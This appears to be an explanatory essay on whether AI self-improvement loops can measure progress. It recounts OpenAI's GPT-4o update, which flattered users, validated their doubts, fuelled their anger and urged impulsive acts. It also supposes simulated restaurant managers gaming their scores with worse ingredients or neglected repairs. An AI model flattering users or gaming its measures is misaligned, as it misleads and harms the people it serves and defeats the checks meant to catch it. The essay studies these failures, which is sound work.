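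OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from becoming sycophantic.

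For example, suppose the main signal takes two points off a flattering answer and user ratings add three. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user ratings, flattery lowers the total reward by one point. If the weights are then made equal, flattery raises the total by half a point, and training starts to encourage it.

Before the launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on separate groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It finished the rollout on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions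 that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

More ratings would not have solved this problem, because they would only have measured people's preference for flattering answers more precisely. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A fully automated loop relying on the same numbers would also have launched the update, since the main warning came from people's impressions. Lambert doubted at the time that AI supervision could detect such changes in a model's tone. But wider use helped reveal the fault within days, and once OpenAI knew what it had failed to measure, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

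Revenue is harder to inflate than ratings because customers have to spend money. But it also depends on prices, advertising and competitors, and a model might keep subscribers by flattering them. Measuring long-term satisfaction is also slow. If each test lasts six months, a loop can complete only two rounds a year. A company with a billion users could partly make up for this by testing a thousand versions at once on a million people each. That would work for writing emails or answering medical questions, which people already ask AI to do every day, but it would produce little data on running a large company, which very few customers do.

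### From a restaurant to a large company

Reed doubts that an isolated AI could learn certain tasks, including managing a company. The difficulty is easier to see with a small business. He discusses a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander that the only way to tell whether a model had become better at running a restaurant would be to have it open and manage a real one.

A loop that tried to improve an AI restaurant manager would start with a model that could already do accounts, read contracts and plan shifts. The AI company could also buy old payroll and sales records. Those records would show what earlier managers did and what followed, but not what would have happened if they had acted differently.

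Answering that question with real trials would be slow. Suppose 80% of restaurants managed by the current version survive their first year, and a new version would raise this to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 900 restaurants for each version, and each round would take a year. Measuring weekly profit would be faster, but a manager can temporarily raise profit by neglecting repairs and staff training.

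A simulator could test far more candidates. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.3 with real performance, while the results of a year's trial in real restaurants correlate at 0.7. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of a thousand simulated managers gives an expected gain of about 0.97 standard deviations of true quality, and choosing the best of ten in real trials gives about 1.08. A poor simulator can therefore produce almost as much real improvement as ten real trials, which contradicts a strict reading of Reed's fourth step. But the formula assumes that the simulator's errors are random. If the simulated customers never notice worse ingredients, a loop will find managers that buy them, and further search will make the food worse.

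Some real results would be needed to find out that the correlation was 0.3. Estimating it from ten real managers would give a standard error of about 0.3, as large as the correlation itself. With a hundred managers, the error would fall to about 0.09. So an improvement loop for restaurant managers would need feedback from real restaurants, but perhaps only a few hundred of them. Reed acknowledges that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy to get this feedback, and he expects companies to consider taking over whole industries one at a time. He considers this the same limit, because it would also be slow and expensive.

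Learning to run a Fortune 500 company is harder because its most important decisions, such as mergers, are rare and their effects take years to appear, so even a fully deployed AI would get little feedback on them. Human executives also get little practice at these decisions, so any skill they have must come largely from smaller decisions, from colleagues and from reading about other companies. This suggests that management skill transfers, and an AI might also acquire it from small companies. But the executives' experience came from real firms, so their example does not show that an AI could learn the same skill inside a data centre.

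### What the forecasters disagree about

Reed cites Patel in support, because Patel had argued that an intelligence explosion would need broad deployment. Patel (2026) has since shortened his forecast. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

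The results in mathematics persuaded Patel. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask powerful questions or open new fields. He considers those abilities central to mathematics but less important in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a recipe trains a better model. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. This supports the view that persistent agents could automate AI research by connecting existing ideas, but it gives much less support to the forecast about every other field, which depends on transfer.

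Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical for a different reason. In a debate with Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep making rapid progress with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data, and a perfect benchmark would not remove that doubt. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently doesn't think mastering games is almost the same as mastering jobs.

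Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, expect fast progress wherever agents can verify success, such as in making AI systems more efficient. They don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement, and their shadow evaluations found that agents lacked the judgement for open-ended research. They also warn of further bottlenecks, including computing power and data from real-world experiments. To explain why these matter, they cite Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole speeds up by

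1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of the work a hundred times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes just under twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the job goes about nine times as fast. This limit applies whether the slow part is a clinical trial or human judgement, so it doesn't depend on flaws in benchmarks.

Lambert forecasts "lossy self-improvement", in which agents become central to AI development but progress is closer to linear than exponential. He gives three reasons. Agents are good at improving a single metric, but the best researchers balance many. Thousands of similar agents would repeat one another's ideas, and people would still compete for computing power. His earlier evidence included an April 2025 claim that abilities in the areas people measured were not accelerating, but METR has since found that they are.

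Lambert (2026) discussed the companies' evidence with JS Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*. Denain thought OpenAI's researchers were probably getting a lot of value from agents, because their spending on OpenAI's coding agent was doubling every month. But he didn't consider the published figures strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. The conversation took place in September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

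The measurement problem matters less if skills transfer well between tasks. If research on mathematics and code also makes models good managers, AI companies don't need a good score for management. If it doesn't, they have to train for management directly, which requires either a trustworthy test or results from real companies. The table lists each disagreement separately, with evidence that could help settle it.

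| Disagreement | What it is mainly about | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Patel, on whether researchers can define good measures of general progress | Measurement | Whether models selected for learning new games quickly also learn new jobs quickly |
| Reed and Patel, on whether better AI research improves other skills | Generalisation | Progress at jobs for which developers had neither training data nor user feedback |
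| Narayanan and Kapoor and Patel, on whether success at verifiable tasks leads to broad self-improvement | Generalisation | Shadow evaluations of newer models on more research questions |
| Erdil and Kokotajlo, on how far AI research can go with fixed resources | Compute and data | Whether progress speeds up while computing power and real data stay the same |
| Lambert and those who expect an explosion, on the value of many more agents | Compute and coordination | How much ten times as many agents achieve on the same hardware |
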